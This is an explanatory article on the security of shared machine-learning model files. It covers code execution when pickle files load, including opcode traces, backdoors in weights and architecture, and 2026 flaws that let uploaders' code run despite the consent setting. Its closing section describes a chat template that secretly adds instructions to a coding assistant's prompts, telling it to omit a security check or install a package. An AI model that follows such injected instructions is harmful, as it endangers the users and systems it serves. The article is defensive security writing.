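# Deserialization attacks and architectural backdoors in shared machine learning model files

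## What a shared model file contains and how it can be malicious

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusted during training on example data. Training a large model takes a lot of data and computing time, so engineers and companies routinely reuse models that other people trained. They download them from model hubs, which are public sites where anyone can share models. In July 2024, *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 752,269 models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, and 41,346 on the second largest. About a year later, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reported over 2.1 million on Hugging Face.

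People who download a model take two separate risks. The download may contain malicious code that runs on the user's machine as the model loads. Even without such code, the model may compute something its user never asked for, such as a wrong answer that only the attacker knows how to trigger. A defence against one risk often does nothing about the other, so it helps to know which parts of a download can cause each.

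### The parts of a model repository

Microsoft's *resnet-50*, hosted on Hugging Face, is an image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Its repository is a version-controlled folder that contains the following, apart from a small housekeeping file.

| File | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 102 MB | The weights, in the safetensors format |
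| pytorch_model.bin | 103 MB | The weights, as a pickle file for PyTorch |
| tf_model.h5 | 103 MB | The weights, for TensorFlow |
| flax_model.msgpack | 102 MB | The weights, for Flax |
| config.json | 69.6 kB | Settings of the network |
| preprocessor_config.json | 266 bytes | Settings for preparing a picture |
| README.md | 2.64 kB | A description for human readers |

The weights are the numbers learned in training. At four bytes each, 102 MB holds about 25.5 million of them. The repository has four copies of the weights. Three are for PyTorch, TensorFlow and Flax, which are frameworks (libraries for building and running networks) with different file formats. An automatic conversion tool added the fourth, in the safetensors format, nearly two years after the original upload. The file list doesn't guarantee that the four copies match, and an attacker who controls a repository can alter one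 without changing the others.

Weights are useless without an architecture, the arrangement of layers and mathematical operations that use them. None of the files above contains one. This classifier's architecture is defined in Transformers, the Hugging Face Python library that the user installed beforehand. This is the most common setup on the hub, but there are two others.

An uploader can put the architecture in the repository as custom Python code. Hugging Face's guide *Loading models* gives the example of a modified ResNet, an image classifier whose layers the uploader wrote. To load it, the user has to set `trust_remote_code` to true. This option is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises turning it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code they have read.

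The uploader can also store the architecture as a computational graph, which lists the network's operations and the connections between them. ONNX, an open format that many frameworks and devices can read, works this way. The uploader shares the graph and the weights together, and a general-purpose program runs them without any Python code written for that network.

These arrangements differ in whom the user has to trust. Someone who loads *resnet-50* through the library relies on the library's maintainers for the architecture and on the uploader for the weights. If the model uses custom code or a stored graph, the user relies on the uploader for both.

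A configuration file such as config.json lists choices like the number of layers, which the library's code reads to build the network. For the example custom ResNet in Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, the settings include the type of building block and the number of output classes. The preprocessor file specifies how software resizes a picture and rescales its pixel values before passing it to the network.

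An image classifier needs nothing more, but a language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. Models for conversation usually come with a chat template as well. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* explains that this template is a script in Jinja2, a language for filling in text templates. The script arranges a conversation in the layout the model expects, marking where each speaker's turn begins and describing any tools the model may use. The user's machine executes this script, though people tend to think of the template as a setting.

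The loading code mostly comes with the library. For *resnet-50*, it reads config.json, chooses the matching class in Transformers, builds a network with random weights and then replaces them with the downloaded ones. According to Hugging Face's guide, the loader uses the safetensors copy if there is one. A different program, or an older script that loads pytorch_model.bin by name, will open the pickle copy of the same model. On PyTorch Hub, another distribution service, the uploader provides the loading code. Digregorio and colleagues describe how a single command downloads a repository from GitHub and runs the Python script in it that builds the model.

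### Code that runs when the model loads

Serialization turns objects in a computer's memory into bytes that can be saved in a file. Deserialization turns those bytes back into objects, and every program that loads a model does this. Some file formats contain only plain data, while others also contain instructions for rebuilding the objects, which the loading program follows.

A pickle file, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is a small program that Python executes on loading. Its instructions can call any callable, meaning a Python function or class that the file refers to by name. Harmless pickle files work this way too. Hugging Face displays the callables it finds in each pickle file, and for Microsoft's classifier it lists four, all ordinary tools for rebuilding arrays of numbers and putting them in order. Google's *vit-base-patch16-224*, an image classifier of a different design,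 has three, all of which also appear in Microsoft's file. A defender therefore learns little from finding instructions in a pickle file, and needs to know which callables they invoke and with what arguments.

Suppose an attacker uploads a copy of Microsoft's ResNet classifier under a similar name, with one extra call in pytorch_model.bin. When a data scientist loads the file without restrictions, Python makes that call, rebuilds all 25.5 million weights and returns a classifier exactly as accurate as the original. The attacker's code runs during loading, before the model classifies any images, and it has the privileges of whoever loaded the file. It can read any documents and passwords that person can read, and it can open network connections in their name. If the loading program runs as an administrator on a company server, the code has administrator privileges there.

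Digregorio and colleagues study an attacker who can make and distribute model files but has no prior access to the victim's computer and no control over its settings. The file may arrive through a public hub or privately, for example by email. Zhao and colleagues found malicious models on Hugging Face, including models that stole credentials from browsers and models that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets a remote attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

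Pickle is the best-known carrier of such code, but the makers of the large frameworks warn about more than pickle. The developers of TensorFlow, Google's framework, treat models as programs in their security policy and equate using an untrusted model with running untrusted code. They include stored graphs, because TensorFlow's operations are powerful enough that users should assume a hostile graph can do anything the process can. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research in which TensorFlow operations gave a model access to files and the network during inference, the stage at which the model answers queries. "Load-time code" is therefore a slightly loose name for this harm, since some hostile operations run only during inference. The term covers any case in which the downloaded file acts on the machine, whether at loading or later.

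PyTorch's *Security Policy* also equates untrusted models with untrusted code, and it recommends distributing a model's weights separately from its Python code. This narrows the problem but does not remove it. Digregorio and colleagues object that sharing only the weights shifts the question of trust to the architecture's code, which the user still has to get somewhere and which brings back the same danger if its source is unverified.

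### Hidden behaviour in the model itself

An attacker can also target the classifier's outputs rather than the victim's computer. The altered ResNet labels ordinary photographs correctly, but it labels any picture "traffic light" if a small checkerboard appears in the corner. This hidden function is a backdoor, and the checkerboard is its trigger, the input pattern that activates it.

The classifier only does arithmetic on pixel values, which is what its user installed it to do. It runs no unfamiliar function and reads no file. The usual test, measuring its accuracy on a set of ordinary pictures, will give a normal result because none of those pictures contains the checkerboard. The standard advice for hostile code, running it in a sandbox closed off from the rest of the machine, does not help either, because the wrong label leaves the sandbox as a regular result and downstream systems act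 on it.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) sorts the known backdoor attacks by the stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training examples, for instance by adding the checkerboard to some pictures and labelling them all "traffic light", so that the model learns the response during training. A weight backdoor is stored in the model's learned numbers, whether the model learned it from poisoned examples or the attacker edited the numbers directly.

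An architectural backdoor is built into the network's operations and connections and does not depend on the learned weights. In the simplest design that Childress and colleagues describe, the image goes through two paths: a normal path that classifies it and a hidden branch that checks it for a trigger pattern. When the trigger is absent, the branch outputs zero and leaves the normal result unchanged. When the trigger is present, the branch's output overrides the normal path and forces the network to give the attacker's chosen answer.

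A weight backdoor could be in any of the four copies of the weights in *resnet-50*. The safetensors copy would preserve it as faithfully as the pickle copy, because a backdoored weight is stored like any other number. The safetensors file can't contain an architectural backdoor, because it holds no architecture and the layers come from the installed library. To deliver one, an attacker would have to persuade the user to accept custom code or a stored graph, perhaps an ONNX version of the same classifier, or tamper with the user's tools. Childress and colleagues discuss how compilers and converters, programs that translate a network into another form, can add a hidden branch to a model that was clean after training.

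A shared model can also cause both harms at once. Custom Python code in a repository defines the architecture and runs on the user's machine, so a malicious author could use it to cause either one. Code that runs during loading can change the network in memory before the user sees it. Even a careful inspection of the weights on disk then gives little assurance, since they may not be the weights in use.

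### What each format can carry

Much of a user's exposure depends on the file format. The table below includes two formats not yet discussed, TorchScript and GGUF. TorchScript is a PyTorch format that saves a network together with its code. A TorchScript archive contains Python source files as well as pickle files, according to *PAIT TCHST 301*, an entry in the security company Palo Alto Networks' database of model threats. GGUF is a single-file format used mostly for running language models.

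| Format | Can it carry executable instructions? | Does it carry the architecture? | Does it carry only numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch files based on pickle (.bin, .pt, .pth) | Yes, calls to any Python callable | Sometimes; a file of weights alone does not | No, even a file of weights is a pickle program |
| TorchScript | Yes, Python source and pickle files | Yes | No |
| Keras/HDF5 (.h5) | Yes, Python code inside Lambda layers | A full model does, a weights file does not | Only in a weights file |
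| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes, through graph operations that reach files and the network | Yes, as a graph | No |
| ONNX | No general code; a limited set of operators, which external libraries can extend | Yes, as a graph | No |
| GGUF | No program code, though it can include a chat template, which is a script | Only its name and dimensions | No, it also holds text such as the tokenizer's vocabulary |
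| safetensors | No | No | Yes, after a short header that describes them |

Keras is a framework closely tied to TensorFlow, and HDF5 is its older file format. A full Keras model may include Lambda layers, which wrap arbitrary Python code, and a file with such a layer can run code when it loads. A full model saved in HDF5 can have the same .h5 extension as the tf_model.h5 file in Microsoft's repository, which its uploader described as weights only. A user cannot tell from the extension alone whether a file contains a full model or only weights.

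ONNX is the clearest example of a format that prevents most code execution attacks but not hidden behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely because ONNX graphs use predefined operators. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) are slightly more cautious. They say an attacker could abuse the operations in ONNX and SavedModel in specific settings, but that nobody had observed a real attack through either format. The predefined operators give no protection against hidden behaviour, because a branch that checks for a checkerboard uses the same additions and multiplications as the rest of the network.

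Zhao and colleagues list GGUF among formats that store both architecture and weights, but the specification from ggml, the software library GGUF was designed for, does not support this. A GGUF file gives the name of an architecture, such as "llama" or "falcon", and dimensions like the number of blocks, but the program that opens the file must supply its own implementation. The specification mentions a stored computational graph only as a future extension that still needs discussion. An attacker therefore cannot add a hidden branch to a GGUF file as they could to an ONNX file. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) recommends GGUF for weights with metadata because it includes no executable code configurations. This reasoning is fair for Python and machine code, but it omits the chat template.

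Safetensors is the strictest of the seven. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes the file as a simple header in JSON, a plain text format for structured data, followed by raw numbers. Data can still do damage if the software that uses it handles it carelessly. TensorFlow's developers give the example of a program that builds a file path from a value in a downloaded checkpoint (a file of saved weights and other variables), which lets whoever wrote the checkpoint choose which file the program opens. Zhao and colleagues rate NumPy's array files as secure but still warn of buffer overflows, in which a malformed file makes the reading program write outside the memory set aside for it. llama.cpp is a widely used program for running GGUF models, and its *Security Policy* tells users to run every untrusted model in a sandbox.

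## How loading a pickle file runs code

Python loads a pickle file by executing it as a series of instructions. These run on the pickle machine, an interpreter that comes with every Python installation and is much simpler than Python itself. Scanners inspect these instructions and restricted loaders limit them, so judging either defence requires a rough idea of how the machine works.

### The pickle machine

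A pickle file is a stream of instructions called opcodes, some followed by a value such as a number or text. The virtual machine that reads the file executes each opcode once, in order. It works mainly on a stack, a pile of objects where opcodes add and remove items at the top. A second area, the memo, stores objects for reuse. When the machine reaches the STOP opcode, it returns the object at the top of the stack to the program that loaded the file.

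Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows about the simplest possible example, a harmless file that holds one sentence of text. The file's five opcodes specify the format version, mark the start of a block of data, push the sentence onto the stack, copy it to the memo and stop.

A pickle file can run arbitrary Python code despite the limits of the machine that executes it. The comments in Android's copy of *pickletools*, Python's own module for examining pickle files, list what the machine lacks: loops, tests, arithmetic and function calls. The last item is misleading, because a pickle program can't define functions but can call existing ones. The same comments describe an opcode called REDUCE, which takes a Python callable and its arguments off the stack, calls it and pushes the result. The callable runs in ordinary Python, where loops and arithmetic are available. The security company Trail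 of Bits drew the same conclusion in *Never a dill moment* (2021): the machine's design rules out self-modifying programs and memory corruption, but two opcodes are enough to run arbitrary Python code.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the opcodes that matter for security into three groups.

| Group | What the machine does | Opcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Looks up a callable or other object by name or number and pushes it onto the stack | GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL, EXT1, EXT2, EXT4 |
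| Invoke | Calls a callable with arguments, or creates an object of some class | REDUCE, NEWOBJ, NEWOBJ_EX, INST, OBJ |
| Alter | Changes an object that already exists | BUILD, APPEND, APPENDS, SETITEM, SETITEMS, ADDITEMS |

An attack needs only an import followed by a call. Trail of Bits points out that an import can run code by itself, because Python executes a module's code when importing it. This method is more limited, since the module must already be on the user's machine.

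Most alterations are routine, such as appending an item to a list. Qin and colleagues count them as sensitive because a pickle program can also alter objects that aren't part of the model, such as a table inside Python that determines which function a later import opcode fetches. BUILD, which restores an object's saved state, overlaps with the invoke group because the machine calls the object's method for restoring its state, if it has one.

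### Why a data format calls functions

Pickle has dedicated opcodes for numbers, text, lists and dictionaries (tables that pair names with values). It has none for classes that libraries define, such as PyTorch's tensor, an array of numbers. Instead, a class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns instructions for rebuilding its objects.

According to Python's *pickle* documentation, `__reduce__` normally returns a callable and a tuple, or fixed sequence, of arguments for it. Up to four optional items can follow, including the object's saved state and any list or dictionary entries it should contain. Python calls `__reduce__` when it saves the object and writes the result into the file as opcodes. On loading, the machine imports the callable, calls it with the arguments and then fills in the rest. The three sensitive groups are therefore normal steps in rebuilding an object,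 and a loader that refused all of them could load little beyond plain data.

Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small library whose tensor class has a `__reduce__` method. The method returns a function and a filename. When someone loads a saved model from this library, the machine calls the function, which opens the file and reads weights from it. Even a harmless model can therefore read from the disk while it loads.

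The loader cannot tell whether a call in the file came from a real class's `__reduce__` method. That method runs on the computer that saves the file, and the loader receives only the resulting name and arguments. An attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` returns a dangerous function, or edit the opcodes directly. The victim doesn't need a copy of the attacker's class.

Pickle saves a function or class as its name and the name of its module, without the code. The developers chose this design so that someone who fixes a bug in a class can still load objects saved with the old version. It limits an attacker to calling functions that the user's machine already has, but a standard Python installation includes functions that pass commands to the operating system and functions that execute any text as Python code. If the file calls a function that executes text, the attacker can include an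 entire program in the file as the argument.

Refusing every powerful function would also block some harmless models. Qin and colleagues found that many ordinary YOLO models, which detect objects in pictures, call `getattr` while loading. This built-in function fetches part of a Python object by name, and an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous.

### A harmless file, step by step

The test cases in Android's copy of *pickletools* include a list that contains the raw bytes `abc`. Versions of the pickle format before version 3 have no opcode for raw bytes, so Python saves them as text, along with a call to `encode`, a standard function that turns the text back into bytes. The call's second argument, `latin1`, is the character encoding.

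The table traces the part of the program that rebuilds these bytes, with a STOP added at the end to make it a complete file. It leaves out the opcodes that copy objects to the memo, since they don't change the stack.

| Step | Opcode | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL `_codecs encode` | the function `encode` |
| 2 | MARK | `encode`, marker |
| 3 | BINUNICODE `'abc'` | `encode`, marker, `'abc'` |
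| 4 | BINUNICODE `'latin1'` | `encode`, marker, `'abc'`, `'latin1'` |
| 5 | TUPLE | `encode`, `('abc', 'latin1')` |
| 6 | REDUCE | the bytes `abc` |
| 7 | STOP | empty; the machine returns the bytes `abc` |

In step 1 the machine imports the module `_codecs` and pushes its function `encode` onto the stack. The marker in step 2 shows where the arguments begin, and in step 5 the machine gathers everything above the marker into one tuple. The function has not yet been called. In step 6 the machine removes the function and the tuple from the stack, calls the function with those arguments and pushes the result.

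A different name in step 1 would turn this file into an attack. If GLOBAL fetches a function that runs operating-system commands, and the text that follows is a command, REDUCE executes the command just as it executed `encode`. By default, the machine imports any class or function named in a file. Python's documentation shows the consequence with a one-line pickle that makes the operating system print a greeting.

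### Why the loaded model still works

If an attacker replaced one call with another, the user would probably notice, because they would get the wrong object back. The attacker can avoid this by adding a call and leaving the original program unchanged, as in the earlier ResNet example.

Trail of Bits demonstrated this with Fickling, its tool for analysing and rewriting pickle files. It used Fickling to insert a call that prints "Hello World!" into a file containing a short list. When loading the new file, Python printed the greeting and then returned the original list unchanged. STOP returns only the object at the top of the stack, so the extra call does not affect the result as long as the original program puts its own object there afterwards.

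The same method works on neural networks. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) added a few opcodes to the start of the pickle program for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The added opcodes made a call that listed the files in the current folder, and the original opcodes then rebuilt the network.

The code an attacker adds can be tiny compared with the rest of the file. Qin and colleagues traced the machine's state after each opcode in a malicious model from Hugging Face. Only two of the 258 states were critical for security, and the rest belonged to routine reconstruction.

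### PyTorch's archive

A PyTorch file is usually a ZIP archive rather than a bare pickle program. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2017), since version 1.6.0 the framework's saving function, `torch.save`, has by default produced an uncompressed ZIP archive with the following entries.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| data.pkl | The pickle program |
| data/ | The weights as raw bytes, one file for each block of memory |
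| byteorder | The order in which the saving computer arranged the bytes of a number |
| version | A version number |

The pickle program contains the names and shapes of the tensors and the calls that rebuild them. It represents the tensors' numbers with persistent IDs, a pickle feature for referring to objects stored elsewhere. When the machine reaches one of these IDs, PyTorch's loader supplies the matching block from the data folder.

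Nearly all of a typical model file is therefore inert data, but the loader has to execute the small pickle program to determine what the numbers represent. As a result, even a file meant to hold only weights can carry an attack. PyTorch keeps a network's weights in a state dict, a table that pairs each name with its tensor. The table is an object of a Python class called `OrderedDict`, so loading even the simplest weights file requires imports and calls.

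Qin and colleagues divide loading into three stages. The framework finds the pickle programs inside the file, the pickle machine executes them, and the resulting objects make up the model. Frameworks accept several kinds of packaging, so a scanner that inspects a file before it is loaded will miss some programs if it looks in fewer places than the framework does. PyTorch, for example, can find a pickle program in a TAR archive.

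The archive's built-in checks don't protect against an attacker. By default, PyTorch stores a CRC32 checksum for each entry, a short number computed from the entry's bytes. The checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters data.pkl can compute a new one.

Besides PyTorch, Casey and colleagues list two tools for saving models that build on pickle and inherit its weakness. Joblib is common for models made with the scikit-learn library, and dill extends pickle to more kinds of objects.

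### Why checking the finished object is too late

PyTorch's developers recommend saving only the state dict, a table of named tensors. A user then loads the model in two steps. `torch.load` reads the file and returns the table, and `load_state_dict` copies the tensors into a network that the user has already built and reports whether all the names match. A safety check between the two steps would be too late to stop malicious code in a pickle file, because unrestricted unpickling runs that code during `torch.load`.

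The user can't examine the table until `torch.load` returns, which happens only after the machine has reached STOP. Any malicious call came earlier in the stream and has already run by then. Any test that needs the finished object, such as checking its type, the shapes of the tensors or the accuracy of the model, therefore comes too late to prevent the call.

A pickle file can run malicious code even if it fails to load. ReversingLabs, a security company, describes a pickle file that was broken near its end. Python executes opcodes as it reads them, so the malicious code had already written a file to the disk when Python reached the broken part and stopped with an error message. A user who saw the error might reasonably conclude that nothing had loaded.

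The hidden code can also change the model itself as it loads, a technique that Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) calls Sleepy Pickle. The attack targets the people who later use the model rather than the computer that loads it. Trail of Bits had warned in 2021 that injected code could make such changes depend on local conditions, such as the time of day, the computer's name or its language setting. A tester could then get a clean model from the same file that gives a customer an altered one.

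Useful checks have to happen before or during loading. Pickletools prints a file's opcodes without executing them, and Python's developers recommend it for files from untrusted sources. Fickling translates the opcodes into readable Python code, also without running them. A loader can also restrict the import step. PyTorch's weights-only loader, for example, refuses any callable that isn't on its allowlist.

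### Warnings since 2001

Python's developers openly discussed the dangers of loading arbitrary pickle programs in 2001, although Kellas and colleagues write that these dangers have been public since 2011. In November 2001, the developer Barry Warsaw noted in a Python bug-tracker discussion, *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, that Python had no built-in safe way to deserialize data from untrusted sources. Five days later, he reported there that the pickle documentation had new text. The *Security* chapter of the Python 2.2 manual advised readers never to unpickle data of dubious origin, such as data received over a network connection.

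As a safety check, Python's loader at the time refused to call functions that nobody had marked as safe for unpickling. In January 2003, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, proposed removing the check. In a message to the other developers, *new features for 2.3?* (van Rossum, 2003), he called it "insane" to unpickle data from an untrusted source and saw no protection that could help.

*PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003), the formal proposal that followed, explained the reasoning. Nobody had ever done the extensive audit needed to prove the check worked, and known bugs made it easy to get around. Van Rossum and Peters thought users were better off knowing that a format was insecure than trusting a protection nobody had examined. Python 2.3 replaced the check with a warning. The current documentation still warns users, now explicitly, that a malicious pickle can execute arbitrary code during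 loading.

Python's developers promise that an opcode will never change its meaning, so that old files stay readable forever. They could hardly remove the dangerous import and invoke opcodes, because the promise covers them and ordinary files depend on them.

The warning about pickle was written for programmers, and many people who use shared models might never read it. In January 2021, Trail of Bits raised its concerns with PyTorch's maintainers and recommended a safer way to save models. The maintainers replied that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking that a model came from a trustworthy source. Trail of Bits considered this insufficient, partly because an attacker can insert code into a legitimate model's file while the accompanying source code still looks clean. PyTorch kept unrestricted loading as the default until version 2.6, which made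 the weights-only loader the default.

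## Code in configuration files, custom modules and templates

Loading a model repository that contains no pickle files can still run the uploader's code. Switching to safetensors prevents the weights file from running code, but the loading library also reads the configuration, which can name Python modules to import or functions to call. A chat template can also change every prompt before it reaches the model.

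### How a configuration file loads Python modules

For an ordinary model, Transformers uses config.json to choose a class from the installed library. A custom model's config.json has an extra entry, `auto_map`, which points to classes in the uploader's own Python files instead. In Hugging Face's example, a modified ResNet, one Python file defines the settings and another defines the layers. The `auto_map` entry connects them to `AutoModel`, the general-purpose class that users call to load models of any architecture.

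When someone loads this ResNet, the library downloads config.json, finds the `auto_map` entry and checks whether the user set `trust_remote_code` to true. If so, it downloads the two Python files, imports them, builds the network they define and loads the weights. Code in those files can therefore run before the library loads the weights, whatever their format.

The setting only controls whether the import is allowed. Once the user allows it, Transformers does not confine the code. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still tells users to take extra care with custom models.

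Researchers who invent a new kind of layer have good reason to include its code, since every user would otherwise have to rewrite it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted repositories with custom code on five hubs. They found 36,697 on Hugging Face, or 1.74% of its models. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope, a smaller hub, and all 26 models listed on PyTorch Hub had custom code. The counts rely partly on common file names, so some of these repositories may load without running any code of their own. The study's example is a well-known model, DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a custom configuration script. A company that refuses all custom code may have to do without some models or wait until the library supports them.

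Siddiq and colleagues also examined the code itself and found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading. Four scanners, including ClamAV and PickleScan, flagged none of this code, but that is weak evidence of safety because these tools mainly inspect saved model files. Semgrep, which checks ordinary source code, flagged 4.6% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face. Most of the weaknesses it found there were unsafe deserialization, often in custom code that opens pickle files itself. These are risky coding practices rather than attacks, but they mean that a repository can store its weights in safetensors and still load pickle files through its own code.

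### A configuration field that bypassed the setting

In 2026, security researchers showed that code from the hub could run in Transformers and in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, even when the user left `trust_remote_code` off. Users reasonably expect that leaving it off will stop any such code from running.

The Transformers flaw is listed as CVE-2026-4372 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, by Pluto Security, the company that discovered the flaw, traces it to three design decisions that were dangerous only in combination. The library copied every field in config.json onto its internal configuration object, with no list of permitted fields. An uploader could therefore set an internal field that chooses how the network computes attention,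 the operation that relates each piece of a text to the others. If that field's value looked like a repository name, the library downloaded a Python package from that repository and imported it. Such packages, called kernels, normally contain faster versions of an operation for particular hardware.

The developers had partly foreseen the danger. Transformers discarded the public version of this field when it read a configuration and removed the internal version when it saved one. But it did not remove the internal version when reading, so a value set by an attacker would survive. The import ran regardless of the `trust_remote_code` setting, so the user saw no warning, and the model still worked.

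Pluto Security says the flaw affects versions 4.56.0, released in August 2025, through 5.2.x, and only on machines that have the optional kernels package. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists every version before 5.3.0 in its entry *CVE-2026-4372*. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the change that introduced the flaw.

Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, no longer copies this field or a similar one from config.json. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security objects that the first change is a denylist, which blocks only the fields a developer thought to list. The second change is stronger because it applies no matter how the kernel's name reached the library.

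Affected versions had about 232 million downloads in the six months before the fix, but the attack also needed the kernels package, which had only about 1.7 million. The smaller figure is a better guide to the number of exposed installations, though Pluto Security argues that these included many of the most valuable targets, such as servers with cloud credentials.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw within ten days of the first report, but the public CVE entry did not appear until 81 days after the fix. Until then, users could learn of the flaw only from a brief mention in the release notes, which did not describe its severity. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

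Transformers 5.2.0 had another flaw of this kind. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a malicious repository for LightGlue, a model that matches points between pictures, could override the user's `trust_remote_code` setting during loading, so the uploader could in effect consent to remote code on the user's behalf.

### Checks in the wrong place

Diffusers loads a pipeline, the full set of components that turn a prompt into a picture. A repository can include its own pipeline code, and `trust_remote_code` is supposed to control whether it runs. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes how this control failed before version 0.38.0. The download function checked the repository for custom code, but a later step read the configuration again from disk, searched for custom code by its own rules and imported what it found. Any code that the download function missed and the later step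 found ran without consent.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three ways custom code could run in Diffusers without consent. As OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains, a user could take a model from one repository and its pipeline code from another, but the check covered only the files in the first. The other two ways involved a model already in a local folder, with custom code from either the hub or the folder itself. In both cases, Diffusers skipped the download function, which contained the check.

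In CVE-2026-44827, the loader could run a Python file that the earlier check had not identified as custom code. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* attributes this to the way the loader turned an option the user had left empty into a file name. If a repository contained a Python file with that name, the loader ran it.

CVE-2026-45804 is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Diffusers sent the hub two separate requests, each for the newest version of the repository.

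| Moment | What Diffusers does | Newest version on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Downloads the configuration file alone | Version A, without custom code |
| Immediately afterwards | Checks the configuration and finds nothing that needs consent | Version A |
| During the next 0.3 seconds or so | Prepares to download the other files | The attacker replaces version A with version B, which has custom code |
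| Second request | Downloads the repository's files | Version B |
| After the download | Reads the new configuration and runs the custom code | Version B |

Zaban and Shani got the 0.3-second figure from tests on their own machine, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) gives about 0.5 seconds. With either window, an attacker could hardly hit a chosen victim, but could catch some of the people downloading a popular repository by changing it repeatedly. If 100,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, at an even rate, a 0.3-second window would catch roughly one download for every three changes. People who already had all the files, or who requested a fixed version, were safe from this attack.

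Only CVE-2026-45804 is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, although Zaban and Shani classify all the Diffusers flaws that way. The others work even when the repository never changes. In all of them, the check was separate from the code it was meant to control. Version 0.38.0, released in April 2026, moved the check into the function that handles every import of custom code.

Zaban and Shani found a similar gap in Transformers that affects users who have turned on `trust_remote_code`. Some loading routes fetched the configuration and the code separately, so the code could be newer than the version the user had read. The library printed a warning and ran the code anyway. Hugging Face advises users to load custom models from a fixed revision, which guards against such changes.

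CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in September 2026 that Transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 saved one type of custom Python file to disk before asking for consent. The file still could not run without consent. The US cybersecurity agency CISA nevertheless rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2026-80047, at 7.8 out of 10, while Hugging Face argued for 4.3.

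CERT/CC warned that the saved file might run later, when the user loaded a trusted model. Hugging Face replied that two repositories could not share a file location, because the location includes a unique identifier for the repository's version. It asked for a demonstration, and without one the lower rating seems right. Version 5.17.0 asks for consent before saving the file.

### Executable features of other formats

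Keras's current format, .keras, is a ZIP archive whose config.json describes the network's layers. Its safe mode, on by default, refuses to load Lambda layers that contain arbitrary Python code. JSON contains no instructions, but Keras looked up the names in config.json and called what it found, much as the pickle machine does. Digregorio and colleagues used this behavior to run code with safe mode on.

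In CVE-2025-1550, a configuration could name a function from any Python module in place of a layer, and Keras would import and call it. Keras 3.9 restricted imports to a short list of modules, mostly its own. Digregorio and colleagues then built an attack from functions inside Keras, including one that switches safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906). They also found that Keras silently ignored safe mode when it loaded older HDF5 files (CVE-2025-9905). Keras 3.11.3 extended safe mode to these files.

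Google's security team first declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability. It told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary, a protection that users can rely on against an attacker. The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway.

Two 2026 advisories describe further failures of Keras's safe mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) reports that version 3.13.0 loaded an attacker's TensorFlow SavedModel through a Keras wrapper layer even with safe mode on, so the attacker's code could run during inference. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026), version 3.14.0 did not enforce safe mode for Lambda layers when the setting had no value, which was the default in some uses.

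Skops, an alternative to pickle for scikit-learn models, also describes a model in JSON. It lists any types it does not trust, and the user must approve them before loading. Digregorio and colleagues found a flaw in this check, CVE-2025-54412. Skops checked the combined name of a module and a function but then took the function from a different module, so a user could approve a harmless name and run something else. Version 0.12.0 fixed this.

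SavedModel and TorchScript files contain executable content by design, so code in them can run without such a flaw. A TorchScript file contains source code in a restricted form of Python, which PyTorch compiles and runs as part of the model.

Dataset repositories can also contain malicious code. Some have included loading scripts, which are Python programs that fetch the examples and arrange them for training. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work that found several malicious loading scripts on Hugging Face. Someone who inspects only the model can therefore miss code that runs during later training. Zaban and Shani describe a July 2026 incident in which a malicious dataset ran code inside Hugging Face's own data-processing system.

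### Chat templates

A GGUF file contains no Python code, but its chat template can change what the model is likely to generate. Each time the user sends a message, the program that runs the model passes the conversation through the template to produce the text the model receives.

These templates are written in Jinja2, which has conditions and loops, and a template can insert any text its author likes. It could add an instruction the user never wrote or leave out part of the user's message, and it could do so only when the conversation contains a certain word.

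Suppose a company runs a coding assistant on a GGUF model that a stranger uploaded. The weights are an exact copy of a well-known model's, so comparing the two would show no difference. But whenever a programmer asks for a login page, the file's chat template adds an instruction to leave out a security check. The programmer normally sees only the request and the answer. The model can't reliably distinguish the added instruction from one the company's developers wrote, so it may well follow it.

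The damage can be greater if the model controls a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. The agent could follow an added instruction to install a particular package, using the permissions the user gave it. The attacker's code would then run on the user's machine even though the program that loaded the GGUF file worked as intended.

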